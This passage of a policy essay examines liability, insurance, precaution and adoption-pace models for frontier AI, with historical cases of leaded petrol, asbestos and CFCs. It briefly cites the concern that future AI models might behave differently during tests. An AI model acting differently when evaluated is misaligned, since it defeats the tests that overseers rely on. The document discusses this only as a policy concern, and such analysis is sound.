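Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages that would "pull forward" the cost of such a disaster. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for both the damage and the risk it had taken. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make the amount companies expect to pay about equal to the harm they expect to cause.

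Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, for an expected harm of $100 million. It also has a 1-in-100 chance of a related accident that does $50 million of damage. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay 1% of that, or $100 million. The developer would then face the full expected cost of the catastrophe, and a large company might survive a $10 billion award.

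American courts would probably not allow such an award today. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation, and in this example they are 200 times as large. The award also depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can observe. If jurors put it at 1 in 100,000, the award would be $1 billion. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $100 billion, which the company may be unable to pay.

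Weil accepts that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. That limit is sensible, but it requires the court to answer another difficult technical question. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also concedes that the method works poorly for disasters that give no warning. It also cannot make a company pay for starting a race in which its rivals become careless.

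If AI killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages. Punitive damages could still influence a company beforehand, but only if smaller accidents happened first and somebody sued over them. Liability works much better for accidents that are serious enough to sue over but small enough for the company to pay for.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would mainly use accident law to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI directly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. It also lets a company look for the cheapest precautions instead of waiting for officials to specify them. But a developer that underestimates a danger will also underestimate the damages it may owe, while a rule that takes effect before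 an accident does not depend on that estimate. A Harvard College (2026) notice for one of Weil's talks lists a broader package of strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

The researcher Cristian Trout instead takes nuclear power as a model. Trout would make the developer strictly liable for AI events that cause catastrophic losses or could easily have done so. The liability would be exclusive, meaning victims could claim against the developer but not its suppliers or customers. It would also be limited, and the developer would have to insure against it.

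Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on safety and lobby for stricter regulation. Insurers' risk estimates could also correct for a "winner's curse", in which the developer that most underestimates a danger is the most likely to go ahead. A limit on liability would make the risk easier to insure, but, as in the reactor example, an insurer that can lose at most $16 billion has no more reason than the company to insist on a $50 million safeguard. Trout accepts that insurance is no substitute for regulation.

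### Illinois and the European Union

SB 3444, an Illinois bill introduced in February 2026, would have reduced liability for the largest AI disasters. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for "critical harms" only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

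Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, explains that critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They included attacks with biological or nuclear weapons that AI had helped someone make. A merely negligent developer could therefore have owed compensation for 99 deaths but nothing for 100. The liability shield would have applied to the largest harms, where a company that couldn't pay the full damages already has the weakest reasons to be careful.

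OpenAI backed the bill, and a spokesperson said its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it and called the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind.

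According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in May that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". The company said it had supported the bill as a step towards consistent national standards and had been silent about the liability provision, and some people took that silence as an endorsement. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315. OpenAI's explanation is possible, but the safe harbor was listed first in the official summary of SB 3444 and was hard to overlook.

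In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have kept negligence as the standard but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. That same week its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised at an AI summit in Paris to cut red tape.

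A revised product liability directive survived, and it applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay if a defect in its product kills or injures someone, damages private property or destroys personal data, even if it was not careless. If a case is too technical for the victim to prove the defect or its effects, a court may presume them. The old rules let countries cap total liability for identical products with the same defect at as little as €70 million, and the directive removes that option.

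These rules are weaker than strict liability for everything an AI system does. The victim must still show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, unless a court presumes it. Rabin reports that Schwartz thought American courts were really applying negligence in cases about defective designs, and European courts may also have to ask what a developer could have done better. In most countries, a company can also escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence protects innovation, but it could excuse some of the failures that worry AI researchers most, those caused by behaviour that nobody yet knows how to detect. Businesses cannot claim for their own losses under the directive, and neither can people who lose only money.

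### Insurers and AI

Insurance is supposed to pay the damages that a liable company could not pay alone, but in 2026 American insurers have been preparing to stop covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions that year. State regulators have approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. One exclusion, from W. R. Berkley, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer could refuse a claim merely because someone alleged that AI was involved.

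Insurers have understandable reasons for caution about covering AI. They cannot easily see how a customer uses it, and they have few past losses on which to base premiums. They also rely on accidents being mostly independent. If 10,000 houses each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a year, an insurer can expect about ten fires. But a single fault in an AI model used by 10,000 companies could produce 10,000 claims at once.

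CSIS calls insurance the most important regulator of AI deployment in the United States, but its warning that exclusions could halt adoption is premature. Most existing policies still seem to cover AI, and some insurers that have obtained the right to exclude it, including AIG, do not plan to use that right. Many companies also adopt technologies before they can fully insure against the risks. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and businesses kept connecting their systems to the internet throughout.

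The shortage of insurance already affects the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that, $1.5 billion, in a single copyright settlement. A few specialist insurers will cover companies that use AI, but generally for no more than $50 million.

Developers also pass much of the risk on to customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A small firm that spent $3,000 could recover at most $3,000 from OpenAI, even if a fault in the model ruined the firm. But developers protect customers against some copyright claims. An injured person who has not signed such a contract could still sue the developer, but would have to prove negligence or find another legal basis for the claim.

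Several proposals would have the government take on the risk that private insurers refuse. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* recommends a scheme like the Price-Anderson Act, with public oversight and its own pricing model. CSIS would have Congress prepare a similar backstop but introduce it in stages, alongside a national database of AI incidents and licensed auditors of companies' risk management. It notes that nuclear power was an easier case because a single agency oversees about a hundred reactors at known sites.

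A public backstop can help victims but still encourage too much risk, depending on what the government charges for it. The US terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created in 2002, charges insurers nothing in advance and recovers money from policyholders only after an attack. Pool Re, the British equivalent, charges insurers a premium every year. If a government backed AI insurance this way and based the premium on each model's dangers, a developer would pay more for a riskier model before any harm occurred.

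## Precaution when delay also has a cost

A government that charged AI developers a premium for risk would have to estimate the danger before anyone knew its size. Officials face the same problem whenever they decide whether to allow a new technology. Supporters of the *precautionary principle* hold that incomplete proof is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. Their opponents answer that delaying a technology also does harm, because people go without its benefits.

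### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' Earth Summit in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak form of precaution, because officials may still consider what a measure costs, and it does not specify who has to produce the evidence.

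Stronger forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners endorsed this rule in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject a "hard" version, under which anything that might endanger public health or safety stays illegal until its backers prove otherwise. They argue that every revolutionary technology carries some risk, so the rule would block very powerful AI for the foreseeable future, whatever its benefits. Under the European Union's milder version, officials compare the drawbacks of regulating with those of failing to regulate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI invokes precaution in this sense.

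In 2013 the heads of about a dozen large companies, including makers of chemicals and pesticides, asked EU leaders to adopt a rival rule, the *innovation principle*. Under it, officials would assess the effect on innovation whenever they considered a new policy or regulation. Taken literally, this is compatible with the Rio Declaration, since nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without knowing what innovation it would prevent. In practice it gives companies another ground for objecting to a regulation while the harm is unproved.

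The American policy writer Adam Thierer goes further in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He would let people try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and would deal with most problems after they appear. Winter and Bullock say that for AI, this means enforcing existing laws and helping industry set voluntary standards. They have some sympathy with this approach, but point out that hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market. They think people who want no new rules for AI usually doubt, at least tacitly, that it will become very powerful.

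### Sunstein's objection

The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning the insecticide DDT may protect wildlife and people's health, but it may let malaria kill more children. If officials must avoid any step that might cause serious harm, they can neither allow nor ban DDT. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, often the familiar ones.

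Weak precaution avoids this objection, but only because it requires very little. A better reply is to keep a strong rule but apply it only where the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible. Sunstein himself has proposed rules of this kind. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out conditions for basing a decision on the worst case. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face a possible outcome they could hardly accept if they take the risk. The threat must also be realistic, or the rule would apply to any imaginable disaster.

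Advanced AI arguably meets the first and third conditions, but people disagree about the second. Bostrom, for example, thinks people alive today could gain centuries of life from superintelligence.

Some supporters of catastrophic precaution argue that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it settles much about AI. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so delaying it could lead to an infinite loss too. They add that research would continue in rival states. If both choices risk an infinite loss, people have to compare probabilities, and it matters whether they can improve their estimates before they commit themselves.

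### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a piece of wilderness. A developer who waits can still build next year, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. If people may later learn more about what the land is worth in its natural state, building now has an extra disadvantage, because it removes the chance to use that knowledge. The value of keeping the choice open is called *option value*, and it exists even for someone who does not mind risk.

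Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is safe, which has a probability of 90%, and −500 if it is not. Adopting it now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

Now suppose waiting one period reduces any later value by 5%. If society learns during the wait whether the technology is safe, it adopts the technology only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 × 0.95 = 85.5. If society learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a period later, worth 40 × 0.95 = 38.

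Waiting can therefore gain 45.5 or lose 2. It is worthwhile if the chance of learning the truth is above about 4%. If waiting were certain to reveal the truth, it would be worthwhile even if it halved the technology's value. But each further wait that reveals nothing loses more value.

The case for waiting also depends on whether people can withdraw the technology. Suppose that using it reveals whether it is harmful, and that society could withdraw a harmful version after 20 of the 500 in damage. Adopting now would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, slightly more than the best result from waiting. Most of the disagreement about the pace of AI is about whether people learn more by waiting or by using it, and whether they could withdraw it.

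### Gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply option value to a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Society would then want to go back to the old technology, but some sectors that had switched could not. The damage grows in proportion to the new technology's capabilities, because a language model that gets better at writing also gets better at writing disinformation.

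Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. In the main example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being harmful, and any harm would take 20 years on average to appear. Updating by Bayes' rule lowers that chance to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3% after 40. Sectors with the least potential damage should switch first, and the rest should follow at an increasing pace as the danger looks less likely.

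The example also assumes that half of the sectors that switch cannot go back, and that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The new one should take about 40 years to spread to every sector if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

Faster improvement in a technology can call for slower adoption because the potential damage also grows faster, and because a few years' delay loses comparatively little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. This applies mainly to the most dangerous sectors. On the same figures, the first sectors should switch after about 9 years with the faster technology and about 18 with the slower one. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement calls for faster adoption, as common sense suggests.

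The 60-year figure should also be treated with some caution, because the example discounts the future at 4% a year. In the model, the best level of adoption falls towards zero as the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, and a growth rate of 3.8% is already close. Many people expect AI to produce growth above 4%, but the model does not work at those rates because the benefits become infinite.

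Companies in the model bear only part of the damage they may cause, so they adopt the technology too early. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy yet profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax on using the technology would slow adoption everywhere but could not correct the order. Regulators could correct it by taxing each sector differently, or by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it had a better record.

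The result depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Under this assumption, and when adoption is hard to reverse, a cautious society can learn about the danger without being exposed to the harm.

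### Learning from use

The economist Joshua Gans reverses that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, people can discover that a technology is harmful only once it is in use outside the laboratory, and the chance of discovery equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and does damage of 5 in each if it is harmful, and that people discount the second period by 5%. If they would learn nothing from adopting it, they should do so only if the chance of harm is below 20%. But if full adoption reveals whether it is harmful and they can reverse it, the limit rises to about 33%. At a 25% chance of harm, they lose 0.25 on average in the first period. This is outweighed by an average gain of 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71 in the second, because they continue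 only if the technology has proved safe.

Gans compares this with what he calls "lab learning", in which tests can reveal harm without any adoption. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of adoption in the first period. An optimist is someone who, on present evidence, expects AI to do more good than harm.

| | People learn from use | People learn in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
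| They can reverse adoption | Faster | No change |
| They cannot reverse adoption | Slower for an optimist, faster for a moderate pessimist | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay belongs in the bottom right cell. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change how millions of people behave.

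But people can learn about a harm quickly through use only if the harm appears quickly. In Gans's model, full adoption reveals everything by the next period, whereas the diseases that asbestos causes can take decades to develop.

Both kinds of learning have limits for frontier AI. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, note that developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, and future models might behave differently during tests. This supports Gans's doubts about learning in the laboratory, but Bengio and colleagues do not conclude that people should learn from use instead. They want developers to carry the burden of proof, because tests can easily miss problems and governments may be too slow to build the expertise to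 assess models.

A small release can combine the advantages of testing and use. In the earlier example, if 2% of potential users adopt the technology permanently in the first period, and this is enough to show whether it is harmful, the plan is worth about 84.6, almost as much as waiting for a perfect laboratory test. The calculation assumes that 2% of the use does 2% of the damage. That is reasonable if the danger is bad medical advice, but if the danger is a model that helps someone make a pandemic virus, a single user could be enough to cause a pandemic.

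Gans also recommends investing in ways to limit harm after it appears, such as better cybersecurity, and funding a variety of approaches to building AI. A regulator who finds a fault in the dominant design can do little about it if nobody has developed an alternative.

### Growth against survival

Neither model deals with extinction, after which nobody could apply what they had learned. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simplest version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society decides how long to run it. Jones chose the 1% figure only for illustration.

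People should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, since the growth is then worth no more than the risk (1% × 10 = 10%). Jones values a year of life in the United States today at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. How fast it rises depends on their *risk aversion*, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value.

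If risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The ratio then reaches ten only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If risk aversion is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and people should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. In both cases, people should not start at all if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%.

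Jones also considers a one-time risk at launch. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, with and without medical advances that halve the ordinary death rate and so raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
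| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth justifies so little risk in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling there. With risk aversion of 2 and Jones's value of life, current well-being is 6 and the ceiling is 7. Unlimited consumption would raise it by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually supply much of that gain.

Longer lives differ from higher income because people gain the same thing they are risking. The case for taking a large gamble on AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on income. Jones finds that, with risk aversion of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only infinite wealth, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate.

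These calculations treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see the first as worse, which would justify more caution. The model also leaves out spending on safety. Jones (2025) considers such spending in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* and notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

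### When faster growth is safer

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology is harmless, and Jones assumes that a world without AI has no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that standing still is not safe if dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist. Society then faces a *state risk*, which continues for as long as technology stays at its present level.

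If the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology, faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level. Suppose society must pass through a stage with a 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe before somebody invents a defence. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 9.5%.

Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety, for the same reason that Jones's richer societies are more careful. Risk might then rise at first and fall later, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk "Kuznets curve", after an economist who thought inequality followed a similar path. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. The exceptions in their 2024 version are extreme policy failures and cases in which acceleration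 itself adds to the danger.

The second exception could well apply to AI. Some dangers, called *transition risk*, come from taking a step, such as switching on a new kind of system, rather than from the years spent before or after it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), accept that merely bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves the total risk unchanged. But if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the danger, faster growth increases transition risk. The safest pace is then limited, though still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

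Suppose other dangers pose a total risk of 0.1% a year and safe superintelligence would end them. Building it ten years sooner avoids about one percentage point of risk. If rushing raises the chance of a fatal launch from 10% to 12%, the faster route is more dangerous overall.

Readers of an earlier version of the model raised related doubts. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one asked what would happen if growth stopped for a thousand years. In the model, risk would keep accumulating, but the reader expected the danger to fall close to zero because nobody would be inventing new threats. That expectation is too optimistic about nuclear weapons but reasonable for dangers that depend on new inventions. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the earlier model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying dangers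 plausibly come from technology. If so, a society might be unable to buy safety even after growing rich enough to want it.

The result also concerns growth across all technologies, including protective ones, whereas promoting AI speeds up one technology. Bengio and colleagues estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications deal with safety. A government persuaded by Trammell and Aschenbrenner would have good reason to subsidise AI safety research first.

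### How long to wait for superintelligence

Bostrom adds another cost of standing still, the ordinary deaths that occur while people wait. The models that allow for delay assume that safety research steadily reduces the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. In the basic version, people should launch once that chance has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400) and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives 18.6%. From a starting risk of 20%, people should wait about eight months. From 50%, they should wait 9.4 years.

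The wait is so short at 20% because a year's research would lower the risk by two percentage points, to 18%, but 2.5% of people would die during that year. Four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, a loss of two points that cancels the gain. If research halved the risk every year, it would be worth waiting 2.6 years.

As in Jones's model, the result depends heavily on how long people live after success. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, then under the same formula they should wait until the risk was down to 6.4%. Starting from 20%, that would take almost 11 years instead of eight months. The result also depends on how people discount the future. According to Bostrom, if the starting risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of the risk each year, people who value all years equally should launch at once, while those who discount the future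 by 3% a year should wait 29 years.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. People who are old or ill gain most from an early one, while the young and healthy can wait longer for better odds. Nobody fully controls the timing either, so Bostrom does not think the calculation supports any particular policy by itself.

In the later models, safety improves fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can study it directly. A pause of a few months at that point is therefore worth more than the same pause years earlier. Developers then don't need a fixed launch date, because they can test the system, launch early if it keeps passing, and hold back if it fails. Bostrom stresses that this works only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

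A badly timed pause could make matters worse. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one that was needed. Computer chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. These are good reasons to plan a pause carefully, but several are also reasons to prepare for one before it is urgent.

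### Counting the delay but not the harm

A promoter who treats unproved harm as zero would value the technology in the earlier example at 100 now and 95 after a wait, but the true figures are 40 now and up to 85.5 later. The promoter overestimates the benefit and also sees no value in information, because nothing people might learn could change a decision that counts the harm as zero. Delay then looks like pure loss. A regulator who counts only the harm makes the opposite mistake and keeps waiting long after there is nothing left to learn.

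People who set the harm at zero rarely do so on purpose. They tend to do it because evidence of benefits arrives first. Gans points out that studies already show AI making workers more productive, while it is uncertain whether many of the feared harms will occur. A finance ministry can estimate lost investment but has no comparable figure for a disaster that has never happened. If the law also requires the regulator to prove harm, a danger with a 10% probability may have no more legal weight than one with zero probability.

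Promotion can also make a technology harder to withdraw. Thierer's plan to deal with problems as they appear works best when people can still stop using the technology, as in the version of the example where adoption is worth 88. If subsidies have created factories, jobs and millions of dependent users, as they did for coal, withdrawal may no longer be possible, in which case adoption was worth only 40 from the start. Anyone who wants to fix problems later therefore has a reason to limit that dependence, or at least to discover problems early. Legal immunity makes early discovery harder by keeping companies' own research out of court.

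Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but to spend almost without limit on preparing for it, by hiring experts, securing access to information and creating flexible legal powers. They argue that this would cost taxpayers money without slowing companies down, and that it has to begin early because the necessary institutions take years to build. Their plan would preserve the government's ability to act but do less to preserve society's ability to reverse course, since the industry would keep growing while officials prepared.

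Bengio and colleagues propose that governments adopt rules in advance that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Developers would face the strict requirements only if the dangerous capabilities arrived. Officials could also agree on the threshold before any company had a product at stake, just as astronomers agreed in advance what chance of an asteroid impact would require a warning.

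## How promoted products came to be treated as hazards

Governments seldom agree on a danger threshold before a product goes on sale. They let companies sell leaded petrol, asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, for decades before banning them. All three were hazards that society first promoted and later acted to avert, though the shift happened at very different speeds.

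| Product and country | First credible warning | First binding national limit | Ban | Years from warning to ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | 1973 | 1996, for road vehicles | 74 |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931 | 1999 | 101 |
| CFCs, United States | 1974 | 1978 | 1996, with a few exemptions | 22 |

Five conditions might explain the difference: whether people can see the harm, whether they can trace it to a source, whether a substitute is ready, whether the industry is small or varied enough to switch, and whether a regulator can act before the proof is complete.

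### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors (GM), found that a little lead stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Within a year another chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would linger over busy streets. Midgley replied that GM had considered the matter very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken" (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*).

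In 1924 workers making the lead additive for petrol began to hallucinate, and about a dozen died. New York's Board of Health banned sales, according to a timeline in The Nation, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. Industry speakers blamed the dead men's carelessness and said nobody had shown a risk to the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anyone noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to the manufacturer, answered that 27 months of public use should already have revealed any harm. He was relying on learning from use, but two years was too short to reveal slow poisoning.

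A committee then studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban but urged long-term public research, which the Public Health Service never undertook. For the next 40 years the industry paid for all the studies. The only national limit was one the manufacturer accepted voluntarily in 1926.

Alcohol was available as a substitute for lead all along. In a panel in Needleman and Gee's chapter, the historian Bill Kovarik describes how Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on petrol containing 30% alcohol and praised the fuel. By 1925, with money invested in lead, he denied that any alternative existed. Alcohol was expensive to make from farm waste, but about two dozen other industrial countries were using alcohol blends.

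The industry's scientists had long argued that lead was natural in the human body and therefore harmless at ordinary levels. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. But the decisive change came from carmakers. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required them to cut other pollutants, and GM chose to do it with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. This gave GM a reason to want lead removed from gasoline, and it had little to lose because it had sold its stake in the additive business in 1962.

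In December 1973 the EPA ordered a phased reduction of lead in petrol. It based the order on health, so that lead could not return if someone invented a catalytic converter that tolerated it. The additive makers sued and at first won, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, reasoning that under a precautionary law, regulation should come before the harm. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

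Some of the strongest evidence came after the rule. In 1979 Herbert Needleman published a study linking lead in children's milk teeth to a loss of about five IQ points. Manufacturers called this small, but if scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a five-point drop in the average raises the share of children below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1%. Needleman fought the industry for years and is not a neutral historian of it, but the fall in blood lead supports the main point.

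### Asbestos

Asbestos had a longer history of warnings. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its sharp dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1930 two government investigators found lung scarring in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined, and Britain introduced dust controls the next year. The controls covered certain factories but not the builders and shipyard workers who later cut and fitted the material.

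The asbestos industry mostly kept quiet about the danger. In 1935 the president of an American manufacturer wrote, "The less said about asbestos, the better off we are." In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll tied asbestos to lung cancer. Five years later doctors in South Africa linked it to mesothelioma, a rare cancer with hardly any other known cause. By then people could see the harm and trace it to asbestos, and glass fibre and mineral wool could replace it in much insulation. Yet world production kept growing until the late 1970s. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos only in 1999.

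edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts deaths from mesothelioma in the hundreds of thousands. The disease usually appears 30 years or more after exposure to asbestos, so the people profiting from asbestos in a given year were not causing that year's deaths. Many producers also had little else to sell, and Canada, a large exporter, unsuccessfully challenged France's ban at the World Trade Organization.

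In the United States, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a court threw out most of the ban two years later because the agency had not shown that it was the least burdensome way to control the risk. The evidence against asbestos in 1989 was much stronger than the evidence against leaded petrol in 1973, but the EPA lost because it was acting under a different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which required it to prove more. Lawsuits caused much of the decline in asbestos use instead. American consumption had already fallen by more than 90% since 1973, the year an appeals court held manufacturers strictly liable to an insulation worker they had failed to warn. Liability can therefore shrink an industry, though here it did so decades after many of the victims had breathed the dust.

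### CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. Chlorine breaks down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. It acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

DuPont, which owned more than half of American CFC capacity, responded by promising to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile asked Congress to wait two or three years (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). A spokesman said that businesses connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people.

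Consumers turned away from CFC sprays before the government acted. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, and other brands followed. The federal ban on non-essential CFC aerosols came in 1978, according to a timeline by Bass Connections, a Duke University programme. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because other propellants worked. But refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam used more CFCs every year, and by the mid-1980s this growth had more than offset the drop in aerosol use.

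The scientific case then weakened for a time. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but in the early 1980s it cut the estimate to 2–4%. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that no model had predicted. Researchers were still arguing over whether chlorine or some natural process had caused it when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Aircraft measurements firmly linked the hole to chlorine only after the signing. In March 1988 an expert panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

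### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont later told Congress that it had responded to rapid advances in the science. One executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect in the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that there was little left to discuss, because DuPont had committed itself to substitutes in 1986.

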